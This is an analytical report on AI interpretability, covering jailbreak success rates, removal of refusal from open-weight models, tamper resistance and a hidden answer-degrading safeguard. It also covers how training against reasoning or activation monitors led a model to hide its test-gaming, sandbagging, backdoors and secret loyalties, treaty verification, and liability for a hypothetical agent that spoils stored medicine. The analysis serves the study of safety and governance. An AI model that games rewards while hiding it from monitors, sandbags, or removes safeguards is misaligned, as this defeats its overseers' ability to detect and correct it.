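All the weaknesses that FAR.AI found belong to known types, and other developers already use defences against them. Opacity can't explain most of the gap between developers, since all four models are opaque. The UK AI Security Institute similarly concluded from its own tests that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into them. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness.

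FAR.AI assumed a low-effort attacker and held back some attacks. With expert help, the number of universal jailbreaks rose about tenfold for some models. The $14,000 figure therefore measures resistance to one toolkit, and a skilled attacker might do better.

Newer models still let some attacks through. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the security startup Gray Swan, reports how often a jailbreak attempt succeeds. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, the rate was 1.4% on requests about chemical weapons and 2.9% on biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the rates were 5.7% and 6.2%. These rates are per attempt, and an attacker can try many times. In a public contest also held in November 2026, success per attempt ranged from 0.3% on the hardest model to 11.4% on the easiest. A successful attempt may yield only a single answer, which is much less than a universal jailbreak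 gives, so these rates don't contradict FAR.AI's finding that some models held up.

Test results also go out of date quickly. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores on its test of refusals change from one day to the next, which suggests that companies keep adjusting the safeguards around them. A company can fix a hosted model the day someone reports a jailbreak, so a jailbreak that works today may fail next week. A model that scores well today may also do worse by then.

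The UK AI Security Institute does not expect safeguards to prevent all misuse. The cost of building a model with any given ability has fallen quickly, so attackers will eventually get that ability from a model with weak safeguards or none. Strong safeguards on the leading models can delay this and give governments and defenders time to prepare.

### How much misuse of hosted models runs through opacity

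An attacker who can choose between hosted models will probably choose the one with the weakest safeguards. Those safeguards are weak because the developer has put too little effort into them, so interpretability would do little to reduce this part of the risk. A company that hasn't adopted known defences against known attacks is unlikely to adopt a more demanding one based on reading activations.

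Part of the remaining risk comes from the difficulty of judging people. Kramár and colleagues chose to study cyberattacks partly because harmful requests closely resemble ordinary security work. Their selected probe wrongly flagged 7% of harmless security questions and missed 9% of short, plainly harmful ones. Better interpretability might show more exactly what a request would achieve, and even what the model infers about the user, but it could not show whether the user works for the computer system's owner or plans to rob them. It would also do little about stolen weights or a trusted user who abuses an exemption.

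Opacity matters most for the companies with the best defences. They have already dealt with the known attacks, so much of their remaining risk comes from undiscovered jailbreaks. Only a much deeper understanding of the model and its classifiers could show that no such jailbreaks exist. As a rough guess, opacity might account for a fifth of the misuse risk from hosted models across the industry, and closer to half at the best-defended companies. The industry-wide share would grow if weaker developers caught up, because undiscovered jailbreaks would make up more of the remaining risk.

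## Can interpretability research itself do harm?

Companies with the best safeguards have the most to gain from understanding their models more deeply, but the same understanding can help people remove safeguards. It could also let a developer weaken a model's answers without users noticing. A developer who trains a model to pass an inspection tool's checks may end up with a model that passes but still has the flaws the tool was meant to detect.

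### Taking refusal out of open-weight models

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) traced refusal in many chat models to one simple pattern in their activations. Removing the pattern made the models answer harmful requests that they had nearly always refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. This was a success for interpretability because it explained an important behaviour in terms simple enough to test. Other people then used the finding to alter open-weight models so that they seldom refuse anything.

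*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) gives the best count of altered models, based on one large public site for sharing models. The count covers every method of removing refusal, including ordinary retraining. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, people uploaded 3,471 altered models and 8,164 repackaged copies, most of which were compressed to run on ordinary computers. The copies are spread across many accounts and more than one site, so deleting an original does not remove the model. The totals are approximate because an AI model sorted the entries and nobody checked its accuracy.

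For 22 months, people uploaded about 89 originals a month. In November 2025, a program appeared that automated the method based on the refusal finding, and over the next four and a half months people uploaded about 338 a month. The number of people or groups making altered models rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

### What the finding added

The finding was probably less harmful than those figures make it look. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training on new examples) also removes refusal and requires no understanding of the model's internals. People were already publishing models altered this way in January 2024, five months before the refusal paper.

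*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how complete and convincing they were. Tampering could push every model above 0.74 while reducing its score on a general knowledge exam by no more than a tenth. Even fine-tuning with harmless data weakened the safeguards. The most damaging methods all retrained the model, and none required knowing how refusal works.

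The finding did make altering models more convenient. 10a Labs attributes 54% of new originals in early 2026 to the automated program, or about 183 of the 338 made each month. The remaining 155 or so are still well above the earlier 89, so output would probably have grown without the program, although some of the 155 may come from older, manual uses of the same finding. Some of the 183 would exist anyway, because their makers could have used fine-tuning.

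The increase in altered models did not clearly lead to more use of them. 10a Labs also counted 1,643 applications built on altered models and judged a quarter of them explicitly malicious. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025, but the acceleration began months before the automated program existed. 10a Labs links the acceleration to easier ways of installing models.

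The finding is most useful to people who want to do harm, cannot do ordinary fine-tuning, and would not have found a model that somebody else had already altered. There are probably few such people, so the finding seems to add little to the risk of misuse.

### Refusal is less simple than it looked

*Minionese* (2026), a study of how safety training works across languages, summarises two of the later findings that complicate the original result. Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that whole families of patterns can each control refusal. In the same year, Zhao and colleagues found that judging a request harmful and refusing it are separate processes. A model may still register a request as harmful after a jailbreak has stopped it from refusing.

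*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety, for lack of ability and because a request is unclear. Each kind has its own pattern, and the safety refusals resemble one another more than they resemble the rest. Yet pushing a model along any of these patterns had much the same effect on how often it refused harmful and harmless requests. The paper attributes this to a core that all the refusals share, with additional parts that shape how each kind is worded.

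The single pattern was therefore an oversimplification, but it was accurate enough for people who wanted to remove refusal. Someone removing a safeguard needs only one method that works, while a developer has to block every route to a dangerous answer. So partial understanding may help attackers before it helps defenders, at least when attackers have the model's weights.

The separation between detecting harm and refusing is more useful to defenders. A company could train a probe on a model it hosts to pick up the internal signal that a request is harmful, even when a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal.

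### How well defences survive further training

Several groups have tried to build open-weight models whose safeguards resist tampering. The 21 models that Hossain and colleagues tested included five such versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one of them trained against a simulated removal of refusal. All five could still be made harmful. The most resistant version lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but it scored about 0.18 on the general knowledge exam, compared with about 0.45 for the ordinary model.

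Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested what happens when an attacker keeps training a model. They applied six defences to four models and continued the same harmful training at three speeds, 72 runs in all. In every run, the model ended up more harmful than it was at release, by an average of 0.372 on the same kind of 0-to-1 scale. However, one defence kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and in some runs the model lost general ability as it became more harmful. Still, the attacker can decide how long to train after the defender has committed to a design and released the model.

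Leaving dangerous material out of the training data holds up better than training a model to refuse. Discoveries about how refusal works can help people remove it, but this only exposes what the model already knows. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning, more than ten times what defences added after training could withstand, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. However, the models could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in the conversation.

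Running ten thousand steps is cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that an attacker with the skill and a suitable dataset could reverse this safeguard for less than $100 of computing. In their own experiments on models trained on protein sequences, filtering out viral proteins lowered performance on those proteins, and further training restored it. Restoring it cost more for larger models, but at most about $80.

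In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further by suppressing a subject while the model learned everything else. On a model with 1 billion weights, recovering medical knowledge then took more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as after filtering alone. Nobody has shown that this multiple would hold for larger models or for dangerous biology. If it did, a $100 attack would cost about $2,000, which would not stop a determined group. An attacker would also have to find or write the missing text, which is probably the stronger barrier.

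A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) called protections for open-weight models "immature". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still treats tamper resistance as a research goal, and says the best open-weight models are only several months behind the best closed ones.

### A limit that users could not see

Interpretability can also give developers more control over the people who use their models. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its system card described an unusual safeguard against people using the model to build leading AI systems. When users asked for help with tasks such as designing AI chips or building software to train large models, Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively, and the safeguard would "not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison (2026), a short blog post by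 the software developer Simon Willison).

The card named three ways to do this: rewriting the prompt, lightly fine-tuning the model, and steering its activations. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It did not want to help rival developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker protections.

Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies", and other researchers protested too. Anthropic soon stopped hiding the limit but kept it in place. According to the card's changelog for 11 June, Anthropic replaced the hidden safeguard with a classifier that passes such requests to a less capable Opus model. In the company's apps, users see a notice naming the model that answered. Software that connects directly to Fable 5 gets a refusal with a stated reason, unless its developer has chosen automatic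 switching.

Hiding such a limit may make it harder to get around, because someone who sees a refusal can reword the request until it gets through, while someone who gets a mediocre answer may not know there is a limit. But a hidden limit can also mislead honest users. A researcher might build on an answer that the company had deliberately made worse, and an outside tester might rate the model as less capable than it is. The company would have been making the model sandbag, and investigators in the UK's sandbagging game could not reliably tell deliberate failure from ordinary failure.

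The safeguard would have been hard to discover from outside. A tester sending randomly chosen ordinary requests would need about 10,000 (3 divided by 0.0003) for a 95% chance of triggering it at least once, and would then have to notice that the answer was worse than it should have been. A tester could also compare Fable 5 with other models on AI research, but would first need a reason to suspect a limit on that subject.

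Interpretability played only a modest part. Prompt rewriting and fine-tuning don't require reading activations, and a developer can steer a model without understanding much else about it. But more precise steering would make narrow, hidden changes easier, and a company could use them to soften criticism of itself or to favour a political party. Anthropic disclosed its limit, on one page of a 319-page document, and public criticism followed. A company with worse motives wouldn't disclose such a limit, and outsiders who cannot inspect a hosted model's activations would have little chance of catching it, however good the company's own tools became.

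### Training a model against its inspector

The third danger is that developers could ruin the tools they rely on to detect misbehaviour. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how this happened at Google with a model's written reasoning. During one training run, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts, such as gaming a test instead of doing the task, accidentally applied to what the model wrote while reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

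Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the run. If that figure tracks the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. Anyone counting only the mentions would have thought that the problem had more than halved. The penalty probably caused the drop in mentions, because they stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning. The run was small, and Google did not use it for any released model.

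Training against a monitor doesn't always backfire. In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), OpenAI researchers found that adding a monitor of written reasoning to the training reward could produce more capable and better-behaved agents when the training pressure was light. Hiding becomes a problem when it earns more reward than behaving well, as a simple example shows. Suppose a model earns a reward $T$ for doing a task honestly, a shortcut adds $g$, and the developer subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ whenever a monitor notices the shortcut.

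| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Does the task honestly | $T$ |
| Takes a shortcut that the monitor notices | $T + g - \lambda$ |
| Takes a shortcut that the monitor misses | $T + g$ |

If the penalty $\lambda$ is larger than $g$, honesty scores higher than a visible shortcut, as the developer intended. But a hidden shortcut scores higher than honesty whenever $g$ is above zero, however large the penalty is. Training will favour hidden shortcuts if the model ever stumbles on them, even if the model never plans to deceive.

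The same argument applies to monitors that read a model's activations instead of its text, such as probes, sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders, as long as the model can misbehave in some way that the monitor doesn't detect. Activations may be even easier to disguise than text, because if the monitor is a simple formula, as a probe is, the training program can calculate exactly which changes to the model's weights would lower the monitor's score. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Bailey and colleagues in which disguised activations got past defences that read them.

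A perfect monitor would avoid the problem, because the last row of the table would never occur. No existing tool is close to perfect, and a developer can't tell from a falling score whether the model has stopped misbehaving or started hiding it. To find out, the developer needs a second tool that wasn't used in training.

A developer can weaken a monitor without training on it, by using its results to choose a training method. Suppose a company tries 30 variations of its method and keeps the one whose model shows the fewest faults when scanned. That model may have fewer faults, or it may have faults that the scan misses. Training directly on the monitor also favors both outcomes, but more strongly.

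It is safer to trace a fault to its cause than to penalise its symptoms. When Anthropic's researchers found that Claude Opus 4.6 represented some users as foreign speakers, they looked for the training examples responsible instead of penalising the representation. Google says that it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and cites the accidental run as an example of why. Such accidents can still happen despite good intentions, as a similar one did at Anthropic with Claude Mythos Preview.

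### Should researchers publish what they find?

One argument for publishing is that attackers already have other methods. Keeping the refusal finding secret would not have protected open-weight models from fine-tuning, and it might have left governments and companies believing that trained refusal was a stronger safeguard than it is. Publication also helps defenders. Because the method was public, one group could train a model to resist the removal of refusal, although this defence failed. Outsiders can also check results that would otherwise rest on a company's word. If only developers knew how to read and steer models, hidden limits like Fable 5's would be harder to expose.

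The case against publishing interpretability findings is strongest for open-weight models. Security researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software usually tell its maker privately and publish after it is repaired. That doesn't work for model weights that people have already downloaded. The refusal finding took about 17 months to go from a paper to an automated program, and researchers did not produce a lasting defence in that time.

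Another worry is that interpretability speeds up AI development, leaving less time to make AI safe. Goodfire found that it could switch off most of a model's neuron activations with little loss of performance, which suggests a way to run models more cheaply. Finding the mislabelled training examples behind Claude's language switching also made Claude a better product. A developer who understood why a model reasons badly could presumably improve its reasoning.

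Interpretability research has probably had little effect on capabilities so far, since developers still improve models mainly through more computing power, better data and further training. The same fact explains why it has done little for safety. If it becomes good enough to show developers how to remove an unwanted aim, it will probably also show them how to add a wanted skill. People who expect the research to succeed therefore have more reason than sceptics to worry about publishing it.

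On present evidence, publishing general findings and ways to detect hidden aims in models seems worth the risk. Releasing a ready-made program for removing safeguards seems harder to justify, because it adds little to what a paper already teaches researchers and makes misuse easier for everyone else. The hardest case would be a discovery that made powerful models much cheaper to train but did little for safety. Sharing it first with a few outside experts would be defensible, but someone would have to choose them, and the company that made the discovery would have an interest in who was chosen.

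## Can an international AI agreement be verified if models cannot be read?

Sharing findings with outside experts is harder when they work for a rival government. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, each would want evidence that the other was complying, but each would also have reasons to cheat and to keep foreign inspectors away from its best models. A government that had broken the agreement would want tests of its models to miss the violation, whereas a company testing its own model usually wants the test to work.

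Opacity makes some rules harder to verify than others. Inspectors could check a limit on chips without knowing anything about what a model has learned, but checking a ban on models that can design a pathogen would require some of that knowledge.

### Rules about equipment and rules about models

| Possible rule | What inspectors would have to establish | Does opacity get in the way? |
|---|---|---|
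| A cap on AI chips | Where the chips are | No |
| No training run above a set size | What the chips computed | No |
| Only approved models may run in large data centres | Whether outputs come from the approved weights | No |
| No model that can help make biological weapons | What the model could do with any prompt or further training | Yes |
| No model that secretly favours its maker's government | What the model aims at | Yes |
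| No removal of a model's safeguards | Whether the safeguards work, and whether they are still in place | Only for whether they work |

Opacity makes only part of the rule on safeguards hard to verify. It is hard to establish that an approved model's safeguards work, but once inspectors have accepted them, they only need to check that the same weights are running with the same filters around them.

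Most detailed proposals focus on computing equipment. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI soon, drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The agreement would cap the scale of training and check the caps by tracking AI chips. Such a cap is a compute threshold, which *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) defines as a quantity of computing power above which a violation becomes possible. Inspectors then have to account for all computing power above the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this approach to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also controls the ingredients of weapons.

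Opacity is one reason an agreement might limit the size of training runs. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest that an ideal agreement might restrict dangerous development, perhaps by requiring international approval of a safety case. They use the size of training runs as a stand-in because the field understands AI safety too poorly to work with the ideal rule. Size is a crude stand-in because a small model trained on the wrong data could be more dangerous than a large one, and better algorithms let developers do more with the same computing power.

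### Accounting for chips and training runs

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, divide the inspectors' job into four tasks:

1. Confirm that the declared work happened as declared.
2. Confirm that the declared models, data and code obey the rules.
3. Confirm that known data centres did no other large-scale work.
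4. Confirm that there are no large hidden clusters of chips.

Opacity mainly affects task 2, but a state that wants to cheat will exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst. If inspectors would catch 90% of violations in three of the tasks and 40% in the other, a careful cheat faces a 40% risk of being caught.

Verification could start with the chips, because few companies can make them and a large training run needs thousands. Inspectors could follow random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, count the chips in each data centre and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers can now spread one training run over several sites. Chips could also help to prove their location by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay in a chip's reply limits how far away it could be.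 The method relies on a secret key inside the chip, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location.

The owners would then declare what each large cluster did, including the weights, training data, code and intermediate results. Trusted computers would re-run random segments of the training by loading a saved version of the model, applying the declared data and code, and checking whether the result roughly matched the next saved version. The 3/$n$ rule for clean trials applies here too. If a state had invented 5% of the segments and every invented segment failed this test, re-running 60 would give about a 95% chance of catching at least one, however long the training took. But a state might be able to fabricate results that pass without having done the work, and Baker and colleagues list better tests for such forgeries as an open problem.

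Inspectors also have to account for the rest of the chips' time. Power meters and similar sensors could show that chips used more electricity than the declared work needed, or that the work was suspiciously slow. These measurements are imprecise. With a 5% margin of error, a state with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 5,000, which Baker and colleagues would count as large-scale AI if it continued for months.

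Hidden chips are a separate problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records a cluster's traffic for later checking, but it does not cover undeclared clusters. Lifland (2026) writes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that doing forbidden work on unmonitored chips can get around essentially any limit on resources for AI research.

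### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent sources of evidence, which they call layers. Each could in principle cover all four tasks, so one layer could catch what another missed.

| Layer | What it would do | Admitted weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Make chips keep signed records of what they ran | Chips may have security flaws that nobody can repair, or come from suppliers the inspectors distrust |
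| Network taps | Record data passing between chips and compare it with the declarations | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware, and taps can't read encrypted traffic without the key |
| Analog sensors | Measure power use and other physical signs, alongside re-running samples | Large margins of error and unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Protect and reward staff who report violations | A violation may involve only a few loyal people |
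| Interviews with staff | Bring out inconsistencies between accounts | People may lie without getting caught |
| National intelligence | Spy on the other side | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The technical layers are far from ready. Baker and colleagues outlined a plausible answer to every way of cheating they identified, but they expect states to be able to get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Nobody has yet built many of these systems or tried to break them. Certified hardware can also be broken, as a graduate student with a laptop showed in 2020 with an Intel security module. Replacing four million insecure AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

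The verification layers that depend on people could start much sooner. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini names 1,254, so a secret project of that size would have many potential informants. Tampering with chips would also need accomplices, so whistleblowers could strengthen the technical layers. But a state could restrict a secret project to a small group of vetted people, and AI may reduce the number of people it needs. Evidence from informants, the best available, is therefore likely to weaken as AI improves.

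Physical access can make up for some of the missing technology. An inspector who can walk through a data centre has less need for a chip that reports its own location. But in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a LessWrong contributor who disclaims expertise, writes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and watching them with inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen.

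A pause also becomes harder to police with time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which the best permitted AI stays frozen while computing power keeps growing. A secret project therefore takes less and less time to reach that level, and the other side has less time to respond. In one worked example, cooperation is sustainable for 18.9 months. That figure depends on the example's assumptions, but growing computing power would shorten the warning time under any fixed cap.

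### Matching outputs to declared weights

A treaty might let approved models keep running while banning new ones. Inspectors would then need to know that a data centre's answers came from an approved model. They can check this because a language model picks each token by a random draw from its list of probabilities. If the operator uses an agreed sequence of random numbers, someone with the same weights and prompt can repeat the draws and should get almost the same tokens.

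Token-DiFR, a method from the research training programme MATS, compares tokens in this way with those predicted by a trusted copy. In one test, the weights were stored at lower precision, which makes a model cheaper to run and changes its answers only slightly. Within 300 tokens, the method could rank an altered sample as more suspicious than an unaltered one more than 99.9% of the time. A completely different model should be even easier to detect.

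Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had built a prototype of this general kind, which runs on its live service and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While developing it, the company began adding cryptographic signatures to all its internal token traffic, which makes later alterations detectable. It has already found one rare, harmless glitch this way. Anthropic now calls the project "inference verification" rather than "provable inference", because there are several ways to gain high confidence in a stream of tokens. It gave no error rates in its update.

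Anthropic built the prototype for its own security, not for a treaty, and Anthropic is checking itself. A signature from the party under inspection proves little unless the inspectors trust the hardware that holds the signing key. Inspectors could avoid relying on that hardware by keeping a copy of the approved weights on a secured computer and recomputing a random sample of the model's answers themselves.

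Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against relying solely on checks that chips run only permitted models. Such checks would support a complete pause on training. Checking that training stays within agreed limits is technically harder but would let some training continue.

Neither check shows what the approved model will do. A model with a planted backdoor would pass every comparison, because its answers come from its declared weights.

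### Testing a model that belongs to the other side

To verify a ban on dangerous capabilities, inspectors have to test the model's behaviour. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that such a treaty would most need attested evaluations, which let outsiders confirm that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test. Attestation would stop a state from swapping in a weaker model or inventing results, but it would not stop the model itself from deliberately underperforming on the test.

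In the UK's sandbagging game, investigators misjudged three of five models that a team of only three or four people had prepared. A government would have far more staff, would control all the training and might guess which tests inspectors would run. It could also try to hide a capability behind a cryptographic backdoor. Scher and Thiergart write that many important properties may remain unverifiable even if inspectors can run secure tests on the right model, because the science of evaluations is immature.

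The best method from the UK game, training the suspect model on one correct answer, would be awkward to use under a treaty. Inspectors would have to retrain a rival's model on a correct piece of weapons design, and a state that has one will not want to bring it into a joint laboratory.

A secret loyalty would be harder to find than a hidden skill. A model that favours its maker's government only during a military crisis would pass any test unless the test simulated a crisis that triggered the loyalty.

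### Secrets and the nuclear comparison

Inspectors could use white-box methods to look for concealed behaviour, but states have good reason to refuse the access these methods require. An inspector who copied a model's weights would have the working model, whereas a foreign physicist who learned how a warhead works would still need plutonium and a factory to build one. Baker and colleagues therefore consider declarations of what chips have computed much more sensitive than declarations of where the chips are. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar declaration of location when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

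Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem when they want to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning its design. One solution is an information barrier, in which a detector measures the object's radiation, a computer in a sealed enclosure analyses the measurements, and the inspectors see only a green or red light. From 1996, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed equipment that could confirm, for example, that a container held more than an agreed mass of weapons-grade plutonium, but they never put it into routine use. Another design compares the object's radiation with that of a reference warhead.

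Inspectors of AI systems could build barriers of this kind. With confidential computing, a security feature of some recent chips, each side supplies encrypted data to a program that both have approved. The chip runs the program and releases only the agreed result, such as "pass" or "fail". The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy tools. Baker and colleagues also describe a jointly guarded computer room, where the inspectors would supply and operate the machines and the inspected state would control what left the building.

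Deciding what to measure is harder for AI models than for warheads. Physicists understand the radiation that plutonium gives off, so the two sides can agree in advance which readings matter. Inspectors could compare a model's weights with those of an approved copy, much as they can compare a warhead with a reference warhead. But nobody knows which readings of a model's activations would show that it cannot design a pathogen. A probe for deception produces a number that could be kept behind an information barrier, but the state that trained the model could keep training it until it passed the probe.

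Information barriers also suit audits badly, because auditors need to follow clues and a barrier shows them only a pass or fail result. In Anthropic's test with saboteur models, a person who read the conversations caught two saboteurs that the automated report had missed. Showing human inspectors more would leak secrets, and fixed tests require them to foresee every trick. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI auditors might eventually investigate behind the barrier, after which the operators could wipe the auditors' memory. That is probably the most promising option for inspecting capabilities, but both governments would have to trust an inspector that is itself an opaque model.

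### What governments have agreed so far

Public accounts of the talks between the United States and China up to early December 2026 describe no way of verifying limits on AI. After a September summit in Washington, the two governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue to be held in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Associated Press, 2026). The official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) say the dialogue's purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

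At a second meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump opposed global rules that could stifle AI, while President Xi called for coordination on safety. China's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The leaders are expected to meet again in mid-December, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

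That promise would be very hard to check because it concerns what officers do with a model's advice, so inspectors would need access to military command records and staff. Interpreting the model would not show them whether a person had considered a strike before approving it or merely clicked a button.

Proposals to prepare for verification come mainly from outside government. IFP, an American think-tank, recommends that the US government use its dialogue with China to develop verification measures. It notes that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called in July for the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Lifland proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their computing power among research, safety work and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Companies could start doing this without a treaty,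 and inspectors would later need much the same methods.

### What better interpretability would add

Better interpretability would add almost nothing to the verification of limits on chips, on the size of training runs and on which models may run. The obstacles to verifying those limits are hidden chips, insecure hardware and governments' reluctance to let inspectors in. A treaty built on those limits could work even if models remained unreadable.

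Interpretability could add much more to a ban on dangerous capabilities, because inspectors could look for the capability itself instead of using the size of a training run as a stand-in. The rules could then be narrower, and a large but harmless model would not need a special exemption. But the tools would have to work on a model whose makers were trying to defeat them, which is much harder than helping a company examine its own model. If a state used the strongest kind of cryptographic backdoor, and the method could be extended to language models, no tool would find it in a reasonable time.

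Interpretability would help most with detecting secret loyalties, since there may be no evidence of them outside the model. Searching the training data may be a partial substitute. If inspectors can confirm that a model came from declared data and code, they can search the data for the source of a loyalty, and that search could run behind an information barrier. Access to training data greatly helped investigators in Anthropic's auditing games. However, Baker and colleagues aim to verify large-scale work, so their methods could check a rule covering 90% of the training data but perhaps not one covering all of it. AuditBench planted behaviours with only thousands of sample conversations, which a state could easily leave out of its declaration.

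If models stay opaque, any agreement between governments will probably leave out the rules they can't check. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the gap between the American and Soviet positions on a complete nuclear test ban came down to how many on-site inspections to allow each year. The two sides never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where they were harder to detect from abroad. An AI treaty signed in the next few years would probably cap large training runs and leave each side to assess models' capabilities and loyalties with its own tests and spies.

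## Who is liable when nobody can explain why an AI caused harm?

When someone sues over harm from an AI system, a judge has to decide who pays, even if nobody knows why the system did what it did. In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, Bathaee (2018) argued that opaque AI undermines intent and causation, two ideas found throughout American law.

In a hypothetical case, a warehouse company uses an AI agent to run its cold stores and keep electricity costs down. One night the agent switches off the cooling in a store holding €40 million of a wholesaler's medicines, then switches it back on six hours later. Before anyone notices, the warehouse ships some spoiled insulin, and a patient who injects it ends up in hospital. The logs prove that the agent sent the commands, but its written reasoning mentions only routine checks. The wholesaler and the patient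 want compensation from the warehouse company or the agent's developer.

### Intent

The most serious charges usually require proof that someone meant to do harm, or at least knew the danger and ignored it. Nobody at either company wanted the insulin to spoil. Bathaee gave the example of a trading program that is told to maximise profit and might manipulate a market, although its owner never asked for that. He feared that the most harmful conduct would escape the strictest laws whenever it was carried out by an AI instead of a person.

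Even if reading the agent's activations proved that it aimed to spoil the insulin, that would not show what its developer wanted. What the companies' staff knew matters more. If the developer had seen warning signs in its own tests and sold the agent anyway, prosecutors could argue recklessness. Bathaee adds that blind reliance on a system nobody understands may itself be evidence of wilful blindness, which in American law means deliberately avoiding the truth about something one strongly suspects.

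The break-in at Hugging Face raised this problem in practice. According to the law firm HSF Kramer's briefing *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), the victim's duties to report a breach have not changed. It is less clear how computer misuse offences apply to the attacker, and who is responsible for what an agent does.

### Foreseeability and care

The wholesaler's more realistic claim is negligence, which requires showing that a company failed to take reasonable care and that the harm was foreseeable. Bathaee argues that if even a model's creator cannot foresee what it will do, no reasonable person could, so foreseeability becomes "an arbitrary cutoff for liability". Huberman similarly worries that harm from learning machines may not trace back to anyone's wrongful act.

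This seems too pessimistic. Courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether anyone could have predicted exactly how it would happen. Anyone who lets software control a cold store for medicine can foresee that the medicine might spoil. Bathaee's own proposal is similar. When a company lets an opaque AI act alone, he would have courts consider the possible effects of deploying it without understanding it, instead of asking whether anyone could have predicted the particular act.

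Opacity is a bigger obstacle to showing that the developer was careless in training the model. An expert would have to identify a bad choice of data or method and connect it to the agent's behaviour, which researchers can rarely do. Criticising the controls around the agent is much easier. The warehouse company could have fitted a thermostat that the agent could not override, or required a person to approve any shutdown. The wholesaler may therefore have a stronger case against the warehouse company than against the developer, even though the developer knows far more about the model.

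Bathaee's critics think he overstates the machine's role. Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, argues that calling AI "autonomous" and "unexplainable" can mislead people judging whether existing law is adequate. Kim sees the main difficulty as the number of people whose conduct contributes to the harm. Tschider, in *Humans Outside the Loop*, likewise stresses that people choose the data, the design and the tests. In the cold-store case, the developer can blame the warehouse's instructions, while the warehouse can blame the model. Courts would face that dispute even if the agent were ordinary software, though opacity makes it harder to settle.

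Bathaee would put liability on a sliding scale, so that claimants have to prove less the more opaque and less supervised an AI is. Deploying an unsupervised black box might be enough to show a lack of care. Since every leading language model is opaque, courts that applied this strictly would find almost every unsupervised use careless. They would still need to consider what the company let the model control.

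### Causation and proof

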